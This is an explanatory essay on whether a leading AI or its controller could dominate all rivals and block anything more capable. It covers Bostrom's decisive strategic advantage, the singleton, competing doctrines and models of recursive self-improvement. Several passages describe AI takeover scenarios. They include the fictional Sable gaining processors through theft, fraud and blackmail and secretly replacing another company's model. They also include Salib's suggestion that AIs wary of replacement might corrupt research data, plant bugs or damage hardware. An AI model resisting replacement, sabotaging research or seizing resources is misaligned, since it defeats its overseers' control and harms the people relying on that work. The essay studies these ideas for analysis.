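# Would a sufficiently capable AI dominate all rivals? The argument, and the claim that nothing more powerful could be built

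## What "dominant" and "most powerful possible" mean

Since the 1960s, writers on artificial intelligence have argued about what would happen if one machine became much better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Some argue that a sufficiently capable AI, or the company or government controlling it, would overpower every rival. Some go further and claim that no other developer could then build anything better. The underlying idea goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, especially his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

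A government that expects the first sufficiently capable AI to dominate all rivals has reason to race for it and to fear coming second. If that AI also shuts out all later ones, nobody will be able to correct its builders' mistakes. But "dominant" and "most powerful possible" can each describe several situations, and an argument that supports one of them may not support the others.

### Capability and power

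Capability means how well a system performs over a stated range of tasks with stated resources. The range matters because a pocket calculator outperforms any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) introduces the word "savant" for systems that far exceed people in only one or a few domains. A program that predicts how proteins fold is another example. Bostrom reserves "superintelligence" for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", where "virtually" leaves room for gaps. The 2021 paper includes an invented illustration with 20 domains, in which the savant beats people in two and the superintelligence in 17.

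The resources matter because one system may need a warehouse of processors and a week to reach an answer that another reaches on a laptop in a minute. The owners of these systems can do very different things with them.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, objects that he never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. The objection has some merit, because if nobody has said how much intelligence is "sufficient", whichever system wins will count as having had enough, and the claim that sufficient intelligence wins becomes true by definition. Naming the tasks and resources in advance partly fixes this, because a system can then be highly capable and still lose.

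Power is what an actor can bring about in the world. It depends on the actor's capability, resources and position, and on the opposition it meets. A more capable actor can therefore have less power than a less capable one. For example, a firm's AI might be better than every government ministry at research, planning and forecasting, but if its computers are in a building the police can enter, the police can switch them off without being good at any of those tasks.

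The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an argument of this sort in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He also noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. But he allowed that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014. He would, however, have been surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

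Another question is who would hold the power. In the same discussion, a participant suggested that the United States could have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world. Grace found that plausible, but noted that any small group involved in the project would have had a hard time doing the same. Building the weapon did not give a group command of it. With AI, the power could belong to the system itself, the laboratory that trained it, or the state where the laboratory is located. A statement that "the AI" would win is incomplete until someone specifies which of them is meant.

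### Three claims and a worked case

The *dominance claim* is that one system, or its controller, can overcome all existing rivals combined. The *exclusion claim* is that, once such a system exists, no other developer will be able to build a more capable one. The *ceiling claim* is that no more capable system is possible, whoever builds it. These labels are specific to this reference.

Suppose System A scores 90 out of 100 on a fixed set of tasks, and rival systems score 70. (A single score hides the fact that systems can be good at different things, but it will do for now.) Suppose also, generously, that this lead is large enough for A's owner to prevail against all its rivals at once. The dominance claim then holds, but nothing assumed so far prevents one of those rivals from training a system next year that scores 95.

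If A's owner buys up all the chips that rivals would need for training, the rival system that would have scored 95 never appears, and the exclusion claim holds too. But the purchase is what stops the rivals, and A's design is not at a ceiling. A's own engineers have the chips, and with another year of work they might well improve the design and reach 95 themselves. The ceiling claim requires that nobody could do better than A, with any design and any amount of time, and A's market position has no bearing on whether that is true.

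If A were at the ceiling, exclusion would follow trivially, because nothing more powerful could exist. But A would not necessarily be dominant, since rivals could reach the same ceiling and equally matched systems might hold one another in check.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023) describes two scenarios in which machine intelligence reaches a limit. In the "ecosystem scenario", this happens before any one agent gets far enough ahead to take control, and the result is a network of agents that depend on one another. In the "upper-bound scenario", machines designed by humans never get past the sub-human level. In both cases the limit counts against dominance. A limit low enough for many developers to reach would produce many "most powerful possible" AIs, although people who use that phrase tend to imagine a single system at the top.

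People living under a dominant actor could also easily mistake exclusion for a ceiling. If the actor banned all further AI research, including its own, no better system would appear, just as none would appear if no better system were possible. Observers could tell the two situations apart only if they knew about the ban or understood the underlying science.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

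Bostrom's term for the winning position is a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defines as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". This comes close to the dominance claim, but it describes a position that an actor may or may not exploit, and "world domination" covers everyone, including people who were never competing to build AI.

Dominance is relative to everyone else's capabilities, so no fixed level of technology guarantees it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from attack, now and later. Nuclear weapons make that safety hard to achieve, and they could deter even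 a state with far better AI from attacking. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligence, concludes that the technology would yield a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten credible retaliation.

Takahashi says an agent has a decisive strategic advantage when it has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. This definition is more exact than Bostrom's and far more demanding. Conquerors have rarely met it, since they could win by countering only the moves their enemies actually made.

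A reading group discussion of the Spanish conquests in the Americas showed how much depends on the wording. Joshua Fox proposed the conquests as an example, in which Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Other participants replied that the Spaniards had carried diseases to which they were immune, had seized their opponents' leaders, and had gained many local allies who hoped to profit from the change. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have such help too, since it might advise one human faction in a war and be in charge when the war ended. Kokotajlo is right under Bostrom's definition, which includes "other advantages". But if allies and disease contributed much to the conquests, the conquests are weaker evidence about what superior technology does alone.

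Superintelligence does not by definition bring this position with it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) states that a front-runner can be superintelligent without having a decisive strategic advantage, and that a small lead is usually not enough. More recent writing on strategy tends to explain the advantage through weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a doctrine in which advanced AI confers the advantage by enabling its owner to produce new weapons and other technologies that transform both attack and defence.

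A decisive strategic advantage might lead to a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

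Bostrom's definition of a singleton is much less strict about what the agency is. A superintelligent machine could qualify, but so could a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. He even counts a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces on one another, provided it leads them to act as a coordinated whole. People inside a singleton may pursue very different aims, as they do in a liberal democracy. All these variants can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

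A singleton could come about without anyone ever having held a decisive strategic advantage, for instance by agreement, and an actor with such an advantage might decline to use it. Bostrom connects the two ideas in one passage, where he writes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority "to prevent other agencies from catching up", especially in technologies that matter to its security. This is an early, cautious form of the exclusion claim. He adds that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop internal challenges. He makes no ceiling claim, and adding one would make little sense, because an agency has to hold others back only if they could otherwise get ahead.

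### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his book, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions. A *speed superintelligence* can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

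Bostrom's standard example of the speed form is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes his claim that at ten thousand times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours and a millionth of that is just under nine hours.

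The collective form does best on problems that people can break into parts and solve in parallel. In *Superintelligence 5*, her summary of the chapter, Grace shows how it can fall short of the speed form. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The quality form is the hardest to picture. Bostrom compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, which the animals could not close in practice with more time or greater numbers. Grace illustrates the three forms with a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

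The forms differ in what Bostrom calls their *direct reach*, the tasks each can do as it stands. He thinks their *indirect reach* is the same, since any of them could eventually build the other two. But in a competition, it matters how long that takes. If a fast system needs five years to design a qualitatively smarter one, its rivals also have those five years to make progress.

Recent definitions of superintelligence compare it with groups as well as individuals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes it as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. This is a higher standard than outperforming any one person, because a large organisation pools the work of thousands. The report stresses that such a system would not be omnipotent, and does not guarantee that it could cure ageing or rebuild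 matter at will with nanobots.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's book

In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could "design even better machines". Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

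Good's "last invention" is the last one humans make, not a limit on how powerful machines can become. In his abstract, he predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, on principles he does not try to guess. His argument does not cover rivalry between developers. He compares machines with people, so the argument would hold equally well if ten laboratories built ultraintelligent machines in the same week.

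Bostrom introduced the competitive element. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) was mainly about timing and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. His note on singletons appeared in a journal in 2006 and grew out of informal remarks he had published in 2002. It still treated AI as only one of several routes to a singleton, along with nanotechnology, world government and the slow growth of international institutions. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton.

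The 2014 book *Superintelligence* focuses on the machine itself. Its abstract argues that humans owe their dominant position to a few distinctive capabilities of the brain, and that a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could become extremely powerful. The fate of humankind would then depend on the machine, as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The comparison is limited because the gorillas had nothing like a human brain on their side, whereas a laboratory or state that falls behind in AI would usually still have an AI, only a somewhat worse one. Present-day defenders of dominance have in mind this contest between better and worse AIs. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes one of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, as predicting "complete dominance" for those who have superintelligence over those who lack it.

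## The argument that no developer could build anything more capable

Writers who expect one AI to permanently end the competition rarely set out their reasoning step by step. The version below is a reconstruction from statements several of them made for different purposes.

1. The system completes every relevant task, AI research included, faster than any rival.
2. That speed gives it control of the resources that building AI requires, such as chips, energy and skilled labour.
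3. It, or its controller, can overcome or stop every rival.
4. It, or its controller, would choose to do so, and would go on doing so.

Therefore, no developer could build a more capable system.

### Where the premises come from

Premise 1 depends on AI taking over AI research. The 2025 survey *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the expectation that once AI systems do most or all of the research, human ability will no longer limit the pace, and any gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow. Bostrom argues more cautiously in his chapter on decisive strategic advantage. In Grace's summary, he says that if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, thinks a lead of "mere months" could separate roughly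 human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. None of these sources claims that the leader would be faster at every relevant task. The reconstruction needs the word "every" because one slow step, such as building a chip factory, could hold up a leader that had finished everything else.

Aschenbrenner also supports premise 2. He expects automated labour to raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, so that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would be far larger than those of the countries behind. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a leader that uses its advantage to interfere with adversaries' AI development while building economic, industrial and eventually military superiority.

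*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a fictional story about an AI called Sable that gets its resources through crime. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable acquires 2,000 AI processors through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted server capacity. That is enough hardware for Sable to run on, but premise 2 also requires denying hardware to everyone else, and acquiring 2,000 processors falls far short of that.

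For premise 3, the military one, Aschenbrenner's model is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear-armed state. Bostrom comes closer to the argument's conclusion. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* quotes him as saying that the front-runner would have the opportunity to turn its lead into "permanent control by disabling the competing projects".

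Bostrom also supplies premise 4. He thinks an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than people to form a singleton. People often want only a limited amount of something, follow rules that do not always pick the outcome they like best, and have trouble coordinating. He doubts that these traits would restrain an AI as much. Yudkowsky and Soares add a motive. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reports their view that an AI that had broken free would consume the Earth's resources to power itself.

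None of this is a claim that the winning system would be the best possible. Aschenbrenner writes that nobody knows the limits of science, and that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive military advantage. IAPS expects chips and algorithms to scale by many more orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In both accounts, systems much more capable than the winner would still be possible. The closest a developer comes to claiming that no one else could build anything more capable is a line in an Anthropic pitch deck, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes from the news site TechCrunch. The deck predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

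### Who holds the view

The survey, written by four people who work at the London organisations ControlAI and Conjecture, sorts published statements about advanced AI into three groups. It uses the term *dominance doctrine* for the view behind the argument above. Adherents expect whoever first builds superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they assume that the builders will be able to keep the system under control. The survey treats Aschenbrenner as a clear case. It also cites Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Another example is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

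Adherents of the *extinction doctrine* largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they deny that anyone will control it. Most goals that a superintelligence might pursue would require energy, materials and computers, so they expect an uncontrolled system to eventually divert these from human use, and they think nobody could reverse the mistake after switching the system on. Yudkowsky puts the chance of human extinction from such a loss of control above 95 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, puts it at 50 percent. Someone who holds this doctrine can accept all four premises about the AI itself and still think that racing to build it is pointless, because the developer would lose too. Some versions of the doctrine don't require a dominant AI, because humanity could also lose control by handing over one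 economic and political function after another to many different systems, even if no single system overpowered the rest.

The *replacement doctrine* is the loosest of the groups. Its adherents expect AI to take over much or nearly all human work while states, markets and military balances remain recognisable. Many of them expect slow progress. Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, argues that scaling up present methods will not produce human-level AI without further scientific breakthroughs. But the position does not require slow progress. The survey also includes in this group two essays, one by Amodei and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman, in which they predict the automation of most jobs and much faster science, with no country seizing control of the others. Someone who holds this view can accept that one system works faster than all its rivals but reject the inference that it would overpower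 them.

Amodei therefore appears under more than one heading, and the survey lists his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which includes deliberate misuse. The survey acknowledges that many experts hedge across the doctrines. It is a collection of statements, not a poll, so it can show that serious people hold each position but not how many do.

### From "no rival is better" to "nothing better is possible"

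The conclusion that no developer *could* build a more capable system is ambiguous. It may mean that somebody would stop any attempt, or that such a system is impossible. Even if all four premises are true, they concern speed, resources, force and intention, which bear on whether somebody would stop an attempt but not on which systems are possible.

"The most capable system" compares a system with some set of others, but it sounds like a fact about the system alone, which makes it easy to move from premise 1 to the ceiling claim. In premise 1, the set is the rivals that exist, perhaps a few dozen systems. The ceiling claim compares the system with every design that anyone could ever run, a vastly larger set that includes those rivals. The best possible design must therefore be at least as good as the best existing one, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were the same, and the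 premises give no reason to expect that.

The premises also move from speed to capability. A laboratory that finishes each piece of research before another will reach any given result first, but the slower laboratory may still get there. Suppose a leader starts at 100 on some measure of capability and doubles every six months, while a follower starts at 50 and doubles every year. After two years the leader is at 1,600 and the follower at 200. The gap has widened from 50 points to 1,400, as expected under the dominance doctrine, but the follower now has a system twice as capable as the one the leader started with. The claim that "no developer could build a more capable system" must therefore specify the date of the leader's system. A growing lead may keep everyone else below the leader's current system, but it does not by itself keep them below the system that first took the lead.

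The exclusion claim also has a gap. Under premise 3, the system can stop every rival, presumably when it becomes dominant. Exclusion requires it to be able to stop every *later* rival too, including projects that do not exist yet and projects it has not discovered. Bostrom himself notes that very large projects might be easy to monitor, while small ones that their founders kept secret from the outset would be hard to trace. A defender can add "now and at all later times" to premise 3. Premises 3 and 4 would then together imply exclusion, but premise 3 would be much harder to support.

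### The system's own successor

According to premise 1, the dominant system is better placed than anyone to do AI research, and the usual purpose of AI research is to produce better AI. The system could presumably build a more capable successor. If it did, it would not have been the most capable system possible.

The early premises of the dominance argument owe much of their plausibility to self-improvement, which is awkward for anyone who also claims that nothing more powerful could be built. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, describes the loop that advocates of an AI race rely on, in which AIs repeatedly create "their own, much more powerful successor AIs". Good's 1965 argument has the same structure. If a system overtakes its rivals through this loop, then at each step its own successor will soon surpass it.

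A defender might reply that the successor is the same system in an improved form. "The system" then means the original and its successors, and the claim becomes that nobody outside this line will ever overtake it. This is the exclusion claim again, and it doesn't limit how capable the line may become.

A better reply is that a system could be superb at AI research and still fail to improve on itself because there was nothing left to find. This is logically possible, so the successor objection falls short of a strict proof. But the defender would then need separate evidence that a limit exists and that the system has reached it, because being ahead of rivals shows neither. A leader at the limit would also be unable to improve further while rivals below it still could, so its lead would shrink unless it held them back by other means.

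The system might also be able to build a successor and refuse, which, like a ban on research, would leave the better system possible.

### When "dominant" already means "able to stop everyone"

The conclusion follows almost entirely from premises 3 and 4. If an actor can stop every rival, now and later, and will always choose to, then no rival will succeed, whether or not the actor is fast or rich. Premises 1 and 2 support premise 3. They become unnecessary if "dominant" is defined as "able to stop everyone", because premise 3 is then true by definition. The argument then amounts to the claim that whoever can stop all competitors, and does, will have no successful competitors.

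Bostrom's term makes this mistake easy, since a decisive strategic advantage is by definition enough for world domination. Mateusz goes further and coins "DSA-AI" for the kind of AI through which the United States might acquire such an advantage, so it is trivially true that a DSA-AI would deliver it. He avoids circular reasoning by asking separately whether such a technology is possible, whether the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment, and whether trying would still be its best course once other countries had reacted. The answer to any of these questions could be no. He complains that people usually debate only whether to race and take the rest for granted.

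Aschenbrenner's version is not circular, because he defines superintelligence without reference to winning. He describes it as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, so his claim that whoever had them would win is a substantive prediction. Grace points to one way it could fail. An AI might be so capable that all its running copies together outperformed the rest of humanity, and still have no decisive advantage, because different companies and governments controlled the copies. She notes that this is what usually happens with new technologies.

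### Would it choose to, and keep choosing?

Bostrom's case for premise 4 seems strongest for a system that always takes the action that scores highest on some fixed measure of outcomes. For many such measures, more control over the world would mean a higher score. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful AI has to be like this. No physical system can fully calculate which action scores highest, and she describes a range of machines, starting with thermostats, that push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. An AI might forecast Walmart's markets and plan how to keep the company profitable without treating control of the world as a way to do so. Customers would often prefer such a system, because one that pursued its goal by any available means would do expensive damage.

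Grace's argument is about what most AI systems will be like, but Premise 4 requires only that one system, the leader, seek control. Even an AI that doesn't seek control could serve an owner who does. Her point does shift the burden of proof, because extreme capability no longer implies that an AI will try to stop everyone.

A different doubt comes from the law professor Peter Salib. The standard view is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more ability, so an AI that could improve itself would. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that a more capable AI threatens the one that built it for the same reasons that it threatens people. (He says that words such as "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

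His example is an AI that maximises its output of paper clips. If it builds a more capable AI to collect steel, the new machine may dismantle the hardware the old one runs on. Giving the successor the same goal may not help, because if each machine earns credit only for the clips it makes itself, the successor is a stronger competitor. The two could share a single scoring function, so that any gain for one is a gain for both, but training does not reliably give a system the goal that its scoring function rewards. An AI rewarded for making clips by bending metal may come to value the bending itself. Its successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would then make more clips, but by the first machine's values it would be wasting metal.

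Salib considers ways around the problem. Exact copies would have the same goals, but if the goal is "maximise the metal that *I* bend", each copy is still a rival. Faster hardware would be a safer improvement, although it might require a new semiconductor factory, which people could notice. In a shorter version for the Alignment Forum, Salib adds that an AI that altered itself step by step could not count on changing back, since the altered system would want to preserve its new goals.

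Salib then asks which of three abilities an AI would acquire first: seeing the danger in a more capable successor, building one, or building one that shares its goals. He thinks each is harder than the last. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. He therefore expects an AI to see the danger before it can build a more capable successor, and to wait until it has solved alignment before building one. He predicts that progress will level out at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

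The qualification matters because human developers can train a better model whatever the current one would prefer, and Salib thinks they are likely to keep doing so. The prediction also assumes that alignment is as hard for AIs as for people. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests an easier route, in which an AI builds a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust, and that successor does the same. Small steps might work even if one large step would not, though later successors could inherit an error made at any step.

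Yudkowsky and Soares include the same hesitation in their story. Sable tries to improve itself but finds that further training would change its goals and that it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand. So it infiltrates the company Galvanic and replaces an upcoming model with one of its own design. An AI could therefore be wary of a smarter successor and still be very dangerous.

Salib's argument supports premise 4 in one respect. A hesitant AI would have reason to stop people from building more capable systems that it is afraid to build itself, and to avoid being replaced, since developers tend to stop running obsolete models. He suggests that such AIs might corrupt research data, add bugs to code or damage hardware. But the more reluctant an AI is to improve itself, the weaker the case for premise 3, because by staying near human level it gives up the rapid growth that was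 supposed to let it overcome every rival.

The obvious precedent for an AI under human control is the United States when it alone had atomic bombs and did not use them to take over the world. A commenter in Grace's reading group argued that a government would refuse a gamble with equal chances of global supremacy and destruction, whereas an AI without such caution might accept it. Another doubted that the United States could have won, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few cities might not have crippled it. If so, the Americans did not have a decisive advantage, and the case is weak evidence of how people behave when they have one.

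Moral limits and profit can also keep a controller from using an advantage. Mateusz argues that what matters is whether a state can impose its will by means it is morally willing to use, and points out that the United States failed to do so in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against much weaker opponents. A company may expect to make more money by selling its AI than by hoarding it. Christiano says in Grace's post that small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it.

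Aschenbrenner wants the winner to use its advantage to strike a bargain. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs if they agreed to limit the technology's spread. The survey quotes this plan as one that avoids a disabling strike. The result would resemble exclusion, but it would last only as long as governments kept the agreement and could enforce it.

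Permanence is the most demanding part of premise 4. Suppose, for illustration, that the controller has a 5 percent chance each year of relenting, losing interest or making a deal that lets a rival go ahead. The chance of getting through 20 years without a lapse is then about 36 percent. Aschenbrenner would answer that the yearly risk need not stay constant. A dictator with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force would no longer have to fear coups or popular revolts, and could lock in his policies. The survey expresses less confidence that control would stay in the same hands. For example, an engineer could insert a back door into the AI and use it to seize power from the state that had won the race. The new controller might lift the ban on rival projects, so exclusion would continue only if every later controller chose to keep it.

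## Does finishing tasks faster keep an AI ahead?

According to premise 1, the leading system completes every relevant task, including AI research, faster than any rival. But it may be very fast at some tasks and no faster than its rivals at others. Its speed may also matter less than it seems, because a system that works much faster may finish only slightly sooner.

### Quicker steps, more copies, fewer failures

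An AI can finish a job sooner by doing each step faster. This helps with tasks that consist of reading, calculating or writing, but it doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or the construction of a factory.

An AI can also divide a job among many copies of itself. At any one time in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (programs in which a model works through a task over many steps) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Thirty thousand agents could look for bugs in 30,000 files at once, but most of them would be idle on a project where each stage needs the results of the one before.

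Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment in which parallel agents running the company's Claude models worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. The 800 hours are a total across all the agents, so they measure the amount of work rather than the elapsed time. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

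Wasting fewer attempts can matter more than either. If each attempt takes a week and one in ten succeeds, success takes ten weeks on average. If one in two succeeds, it takes two weeks, even though no step is quicker. Anthropic has some evidence on this too. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better research judgement than people, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had gone wrong.

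The "time horizon" figures often cited in discussions of AI progress measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, not its speed in any of these senses.

### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation has a limited effect on the whole. The same reasoning applies to any project. Let *p* be the share of the original working time that somebody manages to accelerate, and *s* the factor by which they accelerate it. Then

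speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and an AI does 90 days' worth of the work a thousand times faster. Those 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the other ten days are unchanged. With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 1000, the whole project goes only 9.9 times faster, and an infinitely fast AI would raise that to 10.

Suppose a rival's AI speeds up the same 90 days of work by a factor of 100. The rival finishes in 10.9 days and the leader in 10.09, so the leader wins by less than a day with an AI that works ten times as fast. If the rival also finds a way to use its slower AI for nine of the other ten days of work, it finishes in about two days, well ahead of the leader. Once both sides have fast AI, finding uses for it in the slow parts of the work is more valuable than making it faster.

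Waiting times have the same effect. Suppose two laboratories are after the same result, and each must run an experiment that takes 30 days. The leader's AI needs one day of thinking and the rival's needs ten, so they finish in 31 and 40 days. Thinking ten times faster has put the leader nine days ahead. That could still be decisive if there is a single prize for finishing first, and the lead grows over repeated rounds, reaching 90 days after ten. But better judgement would help the leader more. If it needed two rounds to find something that took the rival four, they would finish in 62 and 160 days.

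AI companies already run into this limit. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the constraint, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### When the task is AI research

Amdahl's formula describes a single project with a fixed division of labour. Defenders of premise 1 can reply that AI research is different because its product is a better AI researcher. Each small gain in speed makes the next one arrive sooner, so the gains compound.

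Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examine whether this could happen without any additional chips. The question largely depends on a number they call *r*, the returns to research on AI software. Every time the total research effort to date doubles, the efficiency of the software doubles *r* times. (Software is twice as efficient if it achieves the same capability with half the computing.)

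Suppose AIs running on a fixed number of chips do all of a laboratory's research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research each month. But the easy improvements are found first, so each new one takes more effort. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, they don't fully make up for it and progress slows, although it need not stop.

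In the simplest version of the model, twice as many researchers do exactly twice as much work. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, then with *r* = 2 the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. With *r* = 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly, one year later. The table uses the same numbers to show what happens to the lead, giving the software efficiency of each, with both starting from 1.

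| Returns to research | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 3 |
| *r* = 1 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 8 and 4 |
| *r* = 2 | 2 and 1 | 5.8 and 2 | 68 and 5.8 |

The rival is one year behind in every cell of the table. With low returns, that year matters less and less over time, but with high returns it produces an enormous gap in capability. This is the best argument that a small lead in AI research could become a large one, and it holds even if the leader was no better at research than the rival is at the same stage.

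Taken literally, the *r* = 2 curve reaches infinity after about 41 months, which no real software will do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for that mathematical extreme. They are more interested in self-sustaining acceleration, their term for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and chips. They also think Good was too confident that an explosion would follow once machines could design better machines. Even if machines took over all AI research, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

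Eth and Davidson think the evidence on how research effort has improved AI algorithms suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The record of other technologies gives less support to this view. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. But those industries lacked the feedback in dispute here, since better crops, for example, do not design the next generation of crops.

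### Fixed chips and slow experiments

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, but the calculation above counts only their thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers halves the computing each one has for experiments.

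How much this matters depends on whether cleverness can replace experiments. A very good researcher might learn from one small experiment what a mediocre one learns from ten large ones. Or nobody may be able to tell which ideas work at full scale without trying them there. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental computing to try to measure how far each can replace the other, but their findings were inconclusive.

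Eth and Davidson discuss this obstacle and a second one, which is that training a new model from scratch takes months. They conclude that there may be ways around both. In the past, better algorithms have let experiments and training runs use less compute, so the 30-day experiment in the race above might take 15 days after the next round of improvements. The waiting time would then shrink along with the thinking time.

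This works less well if new algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) has become about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 times at small scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of training computing. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is too little computing to use the better algorithms.

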